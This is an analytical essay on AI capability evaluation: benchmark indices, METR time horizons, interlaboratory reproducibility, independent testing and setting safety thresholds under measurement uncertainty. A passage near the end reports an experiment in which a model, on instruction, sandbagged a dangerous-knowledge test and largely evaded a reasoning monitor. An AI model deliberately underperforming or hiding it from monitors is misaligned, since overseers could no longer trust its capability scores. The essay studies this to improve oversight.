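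The correlation between benchmarks partly justifies using a general index such as the ECI. Models that improve on most benchmarks usually improve in dangerous fields too, so an ECI jump of several points is a good reason to test a model for specific dangers. A low ECI is a much weaker reason to skip those tests, because a model can be more capable in a dangerous field than it is on average.

A high score on Epoch AI's index doesn't guarantee competence in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for its employees.

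### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a scale that is easier to picture, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not how long the model can work. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

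METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve,

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b × log₂ t))),

where t is the human time, and a and b describe the model. The 50% horizon is the t at which a − b × log₂ t equals zero. This is nearly the same formula as Epoch AI's, except that human time takes the place of a difficulty estimated from other models' results.

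A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If b is 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A developer who quotes the 50% horizon for its own model and the 80% horizon for a competitor's could make its model's horizon look four times as long, even if the two models are equally good.

GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model can do it.

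Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how a task's difficulty for models relates to the time it takes humans, using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale, and their estimates predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

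The human times are uncertain as well. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that lengthens all the human times raises every model's horizon together, so it affects comparisons between models far less than it affects a claim that a model's horizon is below, say, eight hours.

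Some analysts convert ECI values into time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the 14-point ECI gap between scores of 98% and 96% would mean a sevenfold difference in time horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons converted from ECI values, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These differences may be due more to the tasks than to the conversion. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is messier, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

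### Why time horizons are becoming harder to measure

METR's tests have a ceiling too. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

METR's next update came in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

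Longer tasks can raise the ceiling, but calibrating them takes a lot of human time. One person needs more than three working days to attempt a 27-hour task once, and METR has typically wanted about four attempts at each task. At the current pace, the task would have to double in length in less than four months to stay as demanding for the newest models. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones weren't harder for models, which is a reason to check whether much longer ones are.

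METR therefore also tested work that depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are far from saturated, but comparisons based on them depend on who does the grading. If A's staff and B's staff each graded their own model's proposals, the two sets of grades couldn't be put on one scale unless some graders had marked both.

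## Having independent laboratories repeat the test

Another way to compare A's and B's models is to have an outside laboratory test both. But that laboratory has its own harness, prompts and software bugs, so its scores could also be wrong. Chemistry and engineering laboratories have long dealt with the same problem by checking their results against one another's.

### How testing laboratories check one another

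Suppose a laboratory measures the lead in a water sample ten times with the same equipment and gets slightly different results. Repeatability is how closely those results agree, and reproducibility is how closely results from different laboratories agree. Reproducibility is usually worse, because laboratories differ in equipment, staff and habits. If one laboratory's instrument always reads 5% too high, repeating the measurement there will never reveal the error.

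Some AI benchmarks give widely varying scores even when the same set-up is rerun. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of an identical set-up on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent behaved differently from run to run, and so did the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for every task each time. With that much variation, two laboratories that each ran the benchmark once would get scores more than four points apart about 60% of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

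A laboratory checks whether an instrument reads too high by measuring a reference material, such as water whose lead content a specialist institute has already established. The institute's value is traceable, meaning that a chain of comparisons, each with a stated error, links it to international units such as the kilogram. An accreditation body can also inspect the laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation applies to particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead may not be accredited to count bacteria.

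AI laboratories could copy much of this. A model with downloadable weights makes a good reference material because the file never changes. For example, a new laboratory could repeat the Devstral-2 test described earlier, with five runs on the same tasks in the same harness. If its average differed from the original 63.5% by more than about 1.2 points, the laboratory should look for a fault before testing anything else.

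Traceability is harder because there is no unit of capability to trace a score back to. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology, the science of measurement, and that its results are often impossible to compare. METR's time horizon at least uses a physical unit, but the human completion times it is based on are uncertain. For now, an AI laboratory can mainly trace the exact model, tasks, harness and grader that produced a score.

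### The E_n score

Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends all of them the same sample. The organiser compares each result with an assigned value, which can come from a reference laboratory or from the participants' own results. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories, describes several ways to score the comparison. Calibration laboratories often use the E_n score:

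E_n = (laboratory's result − assigned value)/√(U(laboratory)² + U(assigned value)²).

U is the expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard error, which gives a confidence level of about 95%. A result is acceptable if its E_n is between −1 and 1. When each U is twice its standard error, E_n is half the z used earlier to test A's lead over B, so an E_n of 1 corresponds to a z of 2. Laboratories also use expanded uncertainty to set guard bands, the margins between a legal limit and the value at which they accept a product.

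A laboratory can pass this test by overstating its uncertainty. If it reports a score as 60% plus or minus 30 points, its result will agree with almost any other laboratory's. ISO 13528, a standard on proficiency testing (ISO, 2015), therefore warns that a low E_n indicates success only if the stated uncertainties are valid and the deviation is small enough for the laboratory's customers.

### The 2024 joint test

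In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore ran what was in effect a small proficiency test. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results. It has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which wrote the elicitation guidance discussed earlier. The model is now far out of date, and the institutes knew even then that some of the benchmarks were probably saturated, but their aim was to compare methods.

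On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

Nobody knows the model's true score, so the calculation here uses the US result as the assigned value. The UK stated an error of 0.6 points and the US 0.5. Those are almost exactly the standard errors that the usual formula gives for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so it seems right to double them:

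E_n (UK against US) = 1.6/√(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.0.

Singapore didn't state an error. The formula gives 0.83 points for its first result, or about 1.7 when doubled:

E_n (Singapore's first result against US) = 6.5/√(1.7² + 1.0²) ≈ 3.3.

The UK's result is right at the limit of 1, and Singapore's is far beyond it. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the disagreement to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before it was cut off. After the correction, about 83 more questions counted as correct for the same model, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which gives an E_n of about 0.1 against the US.

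The scores alone couldn't have shown which institute was wrong. The UK's score was in the middle, so a reader might have guessed that Singapore's was a bit low and the US's a bit high. The institutes found the fault because they could read each other's logs, which developers seldom publish. If all three had used the same faulty software, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have looked for a fault.

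The UK's E_n of 1.0 is also too low, because the stated errors include chance variation from the choice of questions, and the institutes all used the same questions. So the 1.6-point gap, or about 21 questions, probably came from a real difference between the two set-ups.

The institutes disagreed even more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. It uses an F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model included.

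| Institute | Set-up | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The E_n for the UK against the US is 9.4, but neither institute had made a mistake. They had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered, and the US had spent extra time improving its own. In a chemistry round, these would count as different methods. If different methods explain a large disagreement, ISO suggests that the organiser report a separate value for each method. The institutes found it useful to report the range of scores across prompting strategies.

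The 9.4-point gap between scores for one unchanged model is more than twice A's lead over B. An outside laboratory can therefore settle a dispute between two developers only if everyone knows which method it used and why.

### Repeating agent tests

The network's third joint exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges. They first agreed on common settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed some settings, and institutes from other countries helped analyse the transcripts.

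A keyword search of the results on one benchmark found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions named a file `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, so the faults don't account for all of these failures.

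If every laboratory downloads the same environment with faults like these, their scores may match closely and still all be too low. The faults may also lower one model's score more than the other's. Laboratories therefore need to read some transcripts even when their results agree.

A shared setting can also go out of date. In this exercise, doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI later found that newer models were still improving at 50 million tokens on its own cyber tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends finding the point at which more tokens stop helping a comparable model, and setting the limit beyond it. If laboratories kept the old limit for consistency, their results would agree but would underestimate the latest models.

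Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud. Two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the grades. The models' grades differed from the people's in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. The people didn't always agree with one another either. If two laboratories use different graders, they should first have both graders mark the same set of transcripts to see how much their grades differ.

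### Do developers' own scores hold up?

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results for the same models. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model for which it had its own score.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
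| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. The seven scores that developers did publish are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

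The test is less sensitive than its standard errors of 2 to 3 points suggest, because here too both sides presumably used the same questions. A developer could have gained two or three points from a better prompt or a lucky run without the test revealing it. Epoch AI also checked only one model per developer, and larger gaps occur, such as the ten points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned earlier. Still, the results are evidence against the suspicion that developers routinely add ten points to their GPQA scores.

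They are much weaker evidence about agent tasks. On GPQA Diamond, the model reads a question and picks one of four answers, so two careful testers have few ways to differ. On a coding task, they can also use different harnesses, budgets and hardware, which have the large effects described earlier.

Outside checks are also scarcer for agent benchmarks, whose results most need repeating. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only one to have reported the score in 15.1% of cases on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

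### Letting outsiders run the launch benchmarks

The May 2026 essay *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, proposes that third parties run every benchmark that developers report at a model's release. At least a week before launch, the developer would give an outside organisation access to the model and tell it which benchmarks to run. The organisation would use a standard method and would have to publish the results at launch. Ideally, several non-profits would share the work, each specialising in an area such as coding or biosecurity.

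Developers could also give their private benchmarks to the outside organisation, which would keep the tasks secret but run them on competitors' models too. A score on a benchmark like OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE would then be much more useful, because readers could compare it with the scores of other developers' models.

The developer would still choose the benchmarks, though, so the outside organisation would also need to run a fixed core set on every model.

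The essay's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. At first they attacked the programme and claimed that no car could achieve the top rating, but a Volvo did five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. An article in Lawfare proposes an AI consortium modelled on an American counterpart, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers. They want accurate results because they also pay for crashes.

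Financial auditing is the essay's other precedent. The US developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression, but those rules and outside auditors weren't enough to prevent a series of corporate scandals, so in 2002 it set up a board to oversee the auditors. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason not to upset its client. A benchmark tester that depended on one developer's fees would have the same incentive.

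Visible failures led to both precedents. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) notes that other fields with established evaluation systems also developed them in response to crises. Cars are also easier to test than AI models, because anyone can buy one from a dealer and crash it, whereas a model may have been trained on test questions published online.

### Objections and replies

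If an outsider runs A's model five times on 500 tasks at $16 per attempt, the highest limit in the earlier example, the test costs $40,000. Running 15 such benchmarks would cost $600,000 for each new model. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small non-profit couldn't. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. It recommends combining money from companies, governments and donors, without depending on any single funder or allowing companies on the board. Laboratories can also save money by limiting repeats. In the third joint exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then hardly changed.

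A dangerous-capability test needs a version of the model with its safeguards off, which a developer won't want to give to many outsiders. If the laboratory uses the developer's interface, its secret test items are also at risk because they pass through the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the laboratory has to trust the developer to comply. Government bodies may find it easier to get sensitive access. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a renegotiated agreement to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

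A standard harness can underestimate a model whose developer trained it for a different one. The essay proposes testing the model in both and publishing both scores, which seems right. If A's model scores 80% in A's harness and 75% in the standard one, customers who use A's harness can look at the first figure and people comparing models can look at the second. But the laboratory should offer B the same option and check that A's harness doesn't give the model answers or extra attempts.

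The developer may release a different model from the one the laboratory tested, either because it kept training the model or because it changed the safeguards. The essay acknowledges that it's hard to verify that the two are the same. For downloadable weights, a digital fingerprint of the file shows whether they match. For a closed model, the laboratory can buy ordinary access after launch and repeat one benchmark. If scores vary by 1.5 points between runs, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, averages of five runs before and after launch should be within about 1.9 points of each other 95% of the time. A larger gap would need an explanation, but a smaller gap wouldn't prove that the models are identical, since a change could affect performance in chemistry but not coding.

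Developers may refuse outside tests because they gain from choosing their own numbers. The essay expresses the hope that once one company submits to such tests, others will look bad if they refuse. It also suggests that governments and large companies could require the tests before signing contracts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Fortune that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage's new institute, AVERI, is developing standards for audits that would examine the companies as well as their models.

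The principle has become less controversial since then. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from a group that campaigns for outside testing, compares a US federal bill with proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, and finds that all three separate the company that builds a model from whoever tests it. They differ on what should follow from a bad result. Under the bill, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a release. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter one, and OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role.

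A week may be too short for the most important tests. A laboratory can run multiple-choice questions in an afternoon, but it may need several days to get a new model working properly in an agent harness and to read enough transcripts to trust the result. A rushed outside test could easily underestimate the model's capabilities, and people would be more likely to believe the low score because the test was independent. When a release decision depends on the result, the developer should delay the launch until the laboratory has finished.

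### NIST's tests on unpublished data

In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a voluntary programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that tests models on unpublished data, so that developers can't have trained on it. Organisations submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring, and plans a public leaderboard that names each model and states the uncertainty of its scores.

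The programme is still small. It started with three tests and the results of one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks. The first tests involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that a model's results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

AITE therefore can't yet help much with a decision about A's and B's models. Its first tasks have little to do with writing software or attacking computers. NIST also tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which may not suit a developer with a launch date. AITE's design could still be useful for testing dangerous capabilities, because the people with the best test material, such as biologists and security agencies, often can't publish it.

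Keeping the data secret also makes NIST's own results harder to check. If its software cut off answers too early, as happened in the 2024 joint test, no outsider could find the error by rerunning the items. NIST could give a second laboratory a sample of the secret items and compare results. It could also run a public benchmark through the same software, so that other laboratories could at least check the software.

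## Setting a capability threshold under measurement uncertainty

Suppose an independent laboratory tests developer A's model on a benchmark of dangerous skills, and the model scores slightly below the threshold at which A's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A would like to treat the model as below the threshold, but the score could easily be a few points too low. A therefore also needs a rule for scores near the threshold. Safety frameworks describe their thresholds at length but rarely include such a rule.

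### How four developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still applied to its releases in autumn 2026, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August, when OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it explained that a model can reach that level in two ways. It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Neither description contains a number, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

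In May 2026 OpenAI restated its levels as three tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law. The tiers are still descriptions; a model reaches the middle tier for biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but they are also descriptions. The clearest numbers are in the definition of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

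The next step is to run automated tests before deployment. OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. A low score can help rule out a crossing, but a high score doesn't prove one, so OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and outside tests, and reaches a "holistic judgment". It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do and promises "appropriate safety margins". It doesn't specify the size of these margins, but gives the example that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, objects that the document contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to look for them in system cards.

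The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, where OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The lower weapons threshold covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues from all the evidence, including scores. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough.

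Only the research threshold involves much arithmetic. A model would meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the usual gain were ninefold per year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold per year.

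The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes its Critical Capability Levels in words. A model reaches the first cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind pairs each level with early-warning tests and sets an alert threshold on them to identify models that might reach the level before the next round of tests.

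xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is the most numerical of the four. It allows deployment only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, for instance about biological weapons, and is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. But these numbers describe how the model behaves with its safeguards on, not what it could do without them. A better filter could bring the first number down while the underlying capability kept growing.

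The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped the sixfold figure that month, along with a rule to spend 1% of training compute on elicitation.

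That buffer and Google DeepMind's alert threshold mainly allow for progress between tests, which can be very fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach High. A margin for progress is necessary, but it doesn't address the error in the current score.

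### How product testing decides near a limit

Any laboratory that tests products against a limit has to deal with measurement uncertainty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which represents the main international measurement and standards bodies, published guidance on this problem in 2012 as JCGM 106.

A tester starts with an uncertainty budget, which lists each possible source of error in the result and gives it a standard uncertainty. A standard uncertainty works like a standard error but can describe any kind of error, including one the tester can only estimate from experience. If the errors are independent, their standard uncertainties combine the same way standard errors do.

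The tester also needs a decision rule. The simplest is to accept every product that measures within the limit, but then a product exactly at the limit passes half the time, and one slightly beyond it passes nearly as often. Under guarded acceptance, a product passes only if its measured value is inside the limit by at least the guard band. For a given measurement, widening the guard band lowers the consumer's risk (accepting a bad product) but raises the producer's risk (rejecting a good one), so lowering both requires a better measurement.

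The guard band can also be on the other side of the limit. Police officers normally issue a speeding ticket only if the radar reading is clearly above the limit, because they want to be sure that the driver broke the law. So where the band goes depends on who should get the benefit of the doubt. When OpenAI announced in August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and tightened its controls, it was in effect using guarded acceptance. A developer that added safeguards only after proof of danger would be putting the band above the limit, as police do.

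### A score of 44% against a limit of 50%

Suppose A and its outside experts agree that a score of 50% on the benchmark represents the capability threshold, and A's model scores 44%. The benchmark has about 270 items, so chance contributes a standard uncertainty of 3 points. The choice of harness contributes more. A's engineers think another reasonable harness could move the score by up to 7 points either way, and have no reason to prefer any value in that range. The standard conversion for such a range is to divide 7 by √3, which gives 4 points. The two combine to

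√(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

Only a true score above the limit is dangerous, so A uses a one-sided guard band. For 95% confidence, its width is 1.645 times the combined uncertainty, or 8.2 points:

acceptance limit = 50 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 41.8%.

The model scored 44%, six points below the 50% limit, but A can't clear the model because its score is above 41.8%. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 12% chance that the true score is above 50%.

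Weak elicitation makes this much worse. Suppose A estimates from its log of configurations that further work on prompts and tools would add 5 points to the score. Metrologists correct for known errors before they allow for unknown ones, so the best estimate becomes 49%, and the chance that the true score exceeds the limit rises to about 42%. A could then clear the model only if it measured a score of 36.8% or less.

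The 12% is also calculated as if A had no idea what to expect before the test. JCGM 106 lets testers use earlier knowledge, such as results from previous batches. If an upward trend across A's earlier models had suggested a score of 55%, give or take 10 points, combining this expectation with the measurement would raise the estimate to 46.2% and the chance of being over the limit to 20%.

The table shows how often each rule would clear a model, depending on its true score.

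| True score | Cleared without a guard band | Cleared with the 8.2-point guard band |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 40% | 98% | 64% |
| 44% | 88% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 55% | 16% | 0.4% |

The drawback of this protection is that a model with a true score of 44%, which is below the limit, would fail this test two times out of three.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a wrongful clearance is R times as bad as a wrongful refusal, clearing the model is worthwhile only when the chance that it is over the limit is below 1/(1 + R). The usual 5% threshold implies that R is 19. A could justify clearing a model with a 12% chance of being over the limit only if it thought a wrongful clearance was less than about seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful clearance were 100 times as bad, the acceptance limit would fall to about 38%.

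Failing the test more often leads a developer to add safeguards than to withhold the model, and developers can estimate the burden of those safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work uses. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The safeguards sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work as well. These are large burdens, but a successful attack on a power grid or a hospital network could easily be far more than 19 times as bad, so the conventional 95% may be too lenient for the most severe harms.

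### Which uncertainty to reduce

An uncertainty budget also shows where more testing would help. In the table, the score stays at 44% and only the uncertainties change.

| Change to the test | Chance | Harness | Combined | Acceptance limit | Does 44% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 41.8% | No |
| Four times as many items | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 43.0% | No |
| Unlimited items | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 43.4% | No |
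| Half the harness uncertainty | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 44.1% | Barely |

Halving the uncertainty from the harness would just barely clear the model, while writing a thousand extra items would not. Running the existing items in a few more harnesses is also probably cheaper than writing new ones. Developers who report only the chance error, as most do, would use a guard band of 4.9 points and an acceptance limit of 45.1%, and would therefore clear a model that fails when harness uncertainty is included.

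### How a capability differs from a length

Two harnesses may give the same model 44% and 51% even if both are working correctly, because the test partly defines the capability. Length is different because the metre is defined independently of tape measures, so if two tapes disagree about the length of a table, at least one is wrong. Metrologists do face part of this problem, which they call definitional uncertainty. It arises when a quantity isn't specified precisely enough to have a single value. They deal with it by specifying more, for example that the length of a steel bar means its length at 20°C.

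AI testers could define the quantity being measured as the score that a skilled team would reach in a month with $10,000 of computing power. The harness error would then no longer be symmetrical, because the team would use the best harness it could build, not an average one. If the team could build a harness that adds 7 points, the relevant score is 51%, which is over the limit even without a guard band. Treating the harness as random error suits comparisons of ordinary performance better than assessments of what attackers could do.

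A model might also distort its own score by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which testers told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it sandbagged on its real tests. But a possible 16-point error in one direction doesn't fit into an error budget of 3 and 4 points, and repeated runs wouldn't reveal it, so developers need separate evidence that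 a model is performing as well as it can.

The limit is uncertain too. Nobody knows whether a model becomes dangerous at 40%, 50% or 60%, because that depends on how well the benchmark represents a real attack and on everything else an attacker has to do. Suppose the experts give their 50% limit a standard uncertainty of 8 points. Adding this to the uncertainty budget raises the combined uncertainty from 5 points to 9.4 and the chance that the model is over the true limit from 12% to 26%. Uncertainty in the limit now accounts for 72% of the total variance, so a more precise score would help little. The best use of money is then a study of whether people with the model get further in a realistic exercise than people without it.

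Product limits have this problem too. Regulators set the permitted level of lead in drinking water without knowing exactly where harm begins, and laboratories then treat the number as given. This works because the regulator has the authority to choose the limit and builds in a safety factor, and the laboratory can't change it. With AI, the same company often chooses the limit, runs the test and wants to sell the model.

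A factory that makes thousands of similar parts can check how often its rule for accepting parts is wrong and adjust it. An AI developer makes only a few leading models a year, and may not learn that it wrongly cleared one until after an attack. A calculated 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model is therefore hard to check against experience.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by basing thresholds on a measure that depends less on the harness. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to judge when a model has reached a shared threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Perplexity needs no tools, retries or prompts, so two laboratories using the same text should get much the same value if they allow for differences in how models split text into tokens. But it is an even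 less direct measure of harm than a hacking benchmark. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests and hasn't specified a threshold.

### The case for stating a rule anyway

Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and because its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. Both objections are reasonable. A limit written in 2024 for a benchmark that models saturated in 2025 would be useless by now. Publishing an acceptance limit also gives a developer a reason to stop elicitation as soon as the score is comfortably below it.

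These objections apply to fixing the rule years ahead, but a developer can also fix it the week before the test. Developer A could write down the benchmark, the elicitation budget, the score that represents the threshold, the uncertainty budget and the confidence it requires, and give the document to an outsider before the first run. This would not make the 50% correct, and the experts would still have to use judgement to choose it, but they would do so before they knew which answer allowed the launch.

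A stated rule also makes it clearer what an override involves. If A's leadership wants to release the model at 44%, it has to argue that the harness uncertainty is 2 points rather than 4, that a 12% chance of being over the limit is acceptable, or that the limit should be higher. Outsiders can check the first claim by running more harnesses, and can at least see the other two. If A states only a holistic judgement, it can release the model without saying which of these claims it believes.

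Under the rule, a benchmark score should be enough to start an investigation but not to end one. If experts watch a model break into a real system, the developer shouldn't clear the model because it scored 35% on the benchmark. OpenAI's governance framework already uses a preset score followed by wider evidence, so it mainly lacks a published margin and a reason for the margin's size.

### Biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

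OpenAI publishes numbers it calls "indicative thresholds" in its system cards. It considers four tests when deciding whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on three of them in September 2026.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
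| ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
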